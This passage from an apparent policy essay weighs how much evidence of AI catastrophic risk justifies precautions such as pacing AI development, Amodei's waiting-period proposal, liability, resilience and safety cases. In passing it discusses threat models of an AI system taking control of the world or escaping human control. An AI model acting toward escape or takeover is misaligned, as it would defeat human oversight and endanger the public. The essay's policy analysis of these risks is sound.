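- Slower progress gives rivals time to compete and gives humanity time to react, so it is harder to see how one AI system could take control of the world.
- Less powerful systems might not be able to destroy humanity. Thorstad notes growing agreement that even using every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that.
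- If the danger is distant, today's safety research may not apply to the systems that eventually cause it, and later generations will be richer and better informed.

The third hurdle is lower than it was when he wrote. Many forecasters now expect that within a few years AI will be able to replace human researchers, and research on today's models may well apply to that AI.

Thorstad also draws conclusions about hopeful forecasts. He thinks windfall clauses, under which AI companies would agree to share profits above a very high level, remain important but become less urgent if extreme profits are less likely. The expected benefits of a clause do fall in that case, but it also costs a company little unless the windfall arrives. Even a small chance of a windfall could therefore justify the effort of negotiating the clause.

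The usual reply to Thorstad is that modest probabilities are enough. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) because they do not trust the probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of similar cases, and poker players can calculate their odds, but AI catastrophe has neither a useful set of similar cases nor a precise model. They call it a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero.

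The AI Futures Project answered that nuclear war has the same problem, though Narayanan and Kapoor do not regard it as speculative. Skilled forecasters have disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The group also recalled early March 2020, when some people thought a pandemic was too uncertain to prepare for. It objected to the assumption that someone who is very unsure about a danger should act as though the danger did not exist.

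This answer refutes anyone who treats an unknown probability as zero, but it does not show that the probability is above any particular threshold. If a policymaker's estimate could reasonably be anywhere between 0.1 and 20 percent, precautions with a threshold of 0.05 percent are easy to justify, and those with a threshold of 30 percent are not. For thresholds within her range, she has to use her judgement.

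### An option to slow down

In 2026 the argument about precautions became an argument about *pacing*, which Leicht (2026) defines in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* as choosing how fast AI development proceeds. Employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

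The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the employees who signed the letter were asking for preparations, not an immediate change of pace. That lowers their burden of proof. Suppose a slowdown would do 100 units of harm and halve the chance of a 1,000-unit loss. It is then worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is above 20 percent, so a government that puts the chance at 10 percent should not slow AI down now. But suppose the government expects better evidence within a year, with a one in five chance of raising its estimate to 50 percent and a four in five chance of lowering it to zero. At 50 percent, a slowdown would prevent 250 units of loss on average, for a net gain of 150 after subtracting the harm it does. Having the tools ready is therefore worth up to a fifth of 150, or 30 units, today.

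The signers need to show a non-negligible chance that people will want to slow down, and a reasonable prospect of building working tools and getting the warning in time. They do not need to show that an explosion is likely. An opponent could answer that the tools would cost too much, or that governments would misuse them.

The signers also have a reason for going to the government. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single company can risk slowing down alone. If a company loses 20 units by slowing down while its rivals carry on, and the chance of the loss falls by only a hundredth, its threshold is 200 percent, which no probability can reach. A company's refusal to slow down alone is therefore little evidence that its leaders think the danger is small.

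### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei signed the letter, and in November he outlined a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a law for the companies that build the most capable models. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Companies would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

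Asking for risk assessments takes less evidence than blocking a model. Assessments are cheap compared with training a model, and the companies hold the records, so even a small chance of serious harm justifies asking for them. Blocking a model costs much more, and Amodei's wording seems to require the government to show, through a defined administrative process, that the particular model is too dangerous.

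The waiting period is harder to judge because its benefits are uncertain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Companies could still do research with their older models while they waited. Amodei therefore has to show that people would use the extra months to make AI safer, because otherwise the delay would only postpone the danger.

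Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland thinks that this wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, which he calls "non-negligible", and he sees some value in the practice. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much less impressed, and compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour and offering to slow down to 85.

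A stronger measure costs more, but it can have a lower threshold. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Suppose a two-month delay costs 1 unit and removes 0.5 percent of the chance of losing 1,000 units. Suppose also that a one-year delay costs 8 units and removes 10 percent of that chance, because a year is long enough to finish useful safety research. The threshold is then 20 percent for the two-month delay and 8 percent for the one-year delay.

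Advocates of a long delay must also show that other countries would slow down or are far enough behind. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. He therefore has the large burden of showing that such an agreement is achievable. If negotiations failed, he would fall back on a slower domestic race.

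### Regulatory capture and liability

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of its own regulation, for example by getting rules that keep out competitors.

Anthropic has a commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf concluded from this that the industry should not be left to regulate itself. A conflict of interest is a good reason to trust Amodei's word less, but it doesn't show whether the rules would work. A seat-belt manufacturer, for example, can profit from a law that saves lives.

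Pigliucci and Boudry discuss a similar accusation, that climate scientists agree with each other to protect their funding. They hold that the accusers must give evidence that the conflict of interest exists and that it affected the findings. By that standard, Sacks would have to show how Amodei's rules would favour Anthropic. Estimates of what testing and evaluators would cost a new competitor would be a good start. If they showed that the rules would shut out most competitors, the plan would do more harm, so its threshold would be higher.

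Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants to discipline AI companies through product liability instead of a system of government approval. Under liability, the burden of proof usually falls on the injured person, who must show after the event that the product caused the harm and that the company is legally responsible.

Liability can work well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Consider a company worth 100 units whose product has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The average loss to the public is 10 units, but the company can lose only 100, so its own average loss is 1. It would not spend 2 units to remove the danger, even though the public would gain. Sacks would need to explain why liability would deter a disaster whose damage exceeded the company's worth, or one that left nobody able to sue.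 Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that liability is not enough on its own.

### Resilience and institutional reform

Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani emphasise preparing society more than slowing AI down. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

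Much of resilience is useful even if no intelligence explosion comes. Suppose better security for hospital computers costs 3 units, prevents 2.5 units of damage from ordinary criminals, and removes a hundredth of the chance of an AI catastrophe costing 1,000 units. Its net cost is 0.5 units, so it is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 5 percent. Without the protection against ordinary criminals, that threshold would be 30 percent. If the security prevented more than 3 units of ordinary damage, it would be worth buying even for someone certain that no catastrophe was coming.

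Advocates of resilience need little evidence about self-improvement to justify spending on resilience, but they would need much more to show that it is enough. Hospitals and governments usually take years to change how they work, and an intelligence explosion could pack years of AI progress into months. Anyone who relies on resilience alone should either show that institutions can adapt that quickly or give good reasons why AI's effects will arrive slowly.

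### Who must show whether a system is safe

A government can require critics to show that an AI system is dangerous before restricting it, or require the developer to show that the system is safe before using it. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a new model is worth using only if its chance of causing a catastrophe is below 0.5 percent, and the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.1 to 2 percent. Neither side can prove its case, so the developer goes ahead if the burden is on the critics and has to wait otherwise.

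There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It has the test results and can run more tests. It also earns the profits, while much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, and a catastrophe might be irreversible. A householder who offers a handyman a ladder is in a similar position, but an AI company offers its product to everyone at once.

The case for putting the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI starts with the benefits that restrictions would delay, including medical treatments. Developers also can't rule out every danger, so requiring complete proof of safety would amount to a permanent ban. And officials who can withhold approval might use that power to favour some companies over others.

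Sacks takes a position between these two. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he holds developers responsible for safety, though he thinks fear of AI is becoming "a panic". Since he opposes an approval system, developers would need good grounds for thinking their systems safe but would not have to show those grounds to a regulator first.

Putting the burden on developers also requires a standard that they can meet. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a rule under which a company must halt development until it convinces outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors under commercial pressure might then approve weak arguments and let companies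 carry on as before, while strict auditors might stop development for too long.

Westover also thinks that the rule would act too late, because it would apply only once the danger was imminent, and that it does not address the risk of someone stealing a model before the company deploys it. He would restrict AI research now, because he considers the companies' recent security failures sufficient evidence that continuing at full speed is unsafe. He therefore bears the burden of showing that a general restriction would do more good than harm, but he does not have to show that any particular model is dangerous.

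A government could also make the burden depend on what a model can do. Companies could release weaker models unless a regulator found a specific danger, but would have to justify using a model that could do most AI research on its own. The government would need to define that level of ability in advance and test for it independently, since a company would have a reason to report that its model fell just below it.
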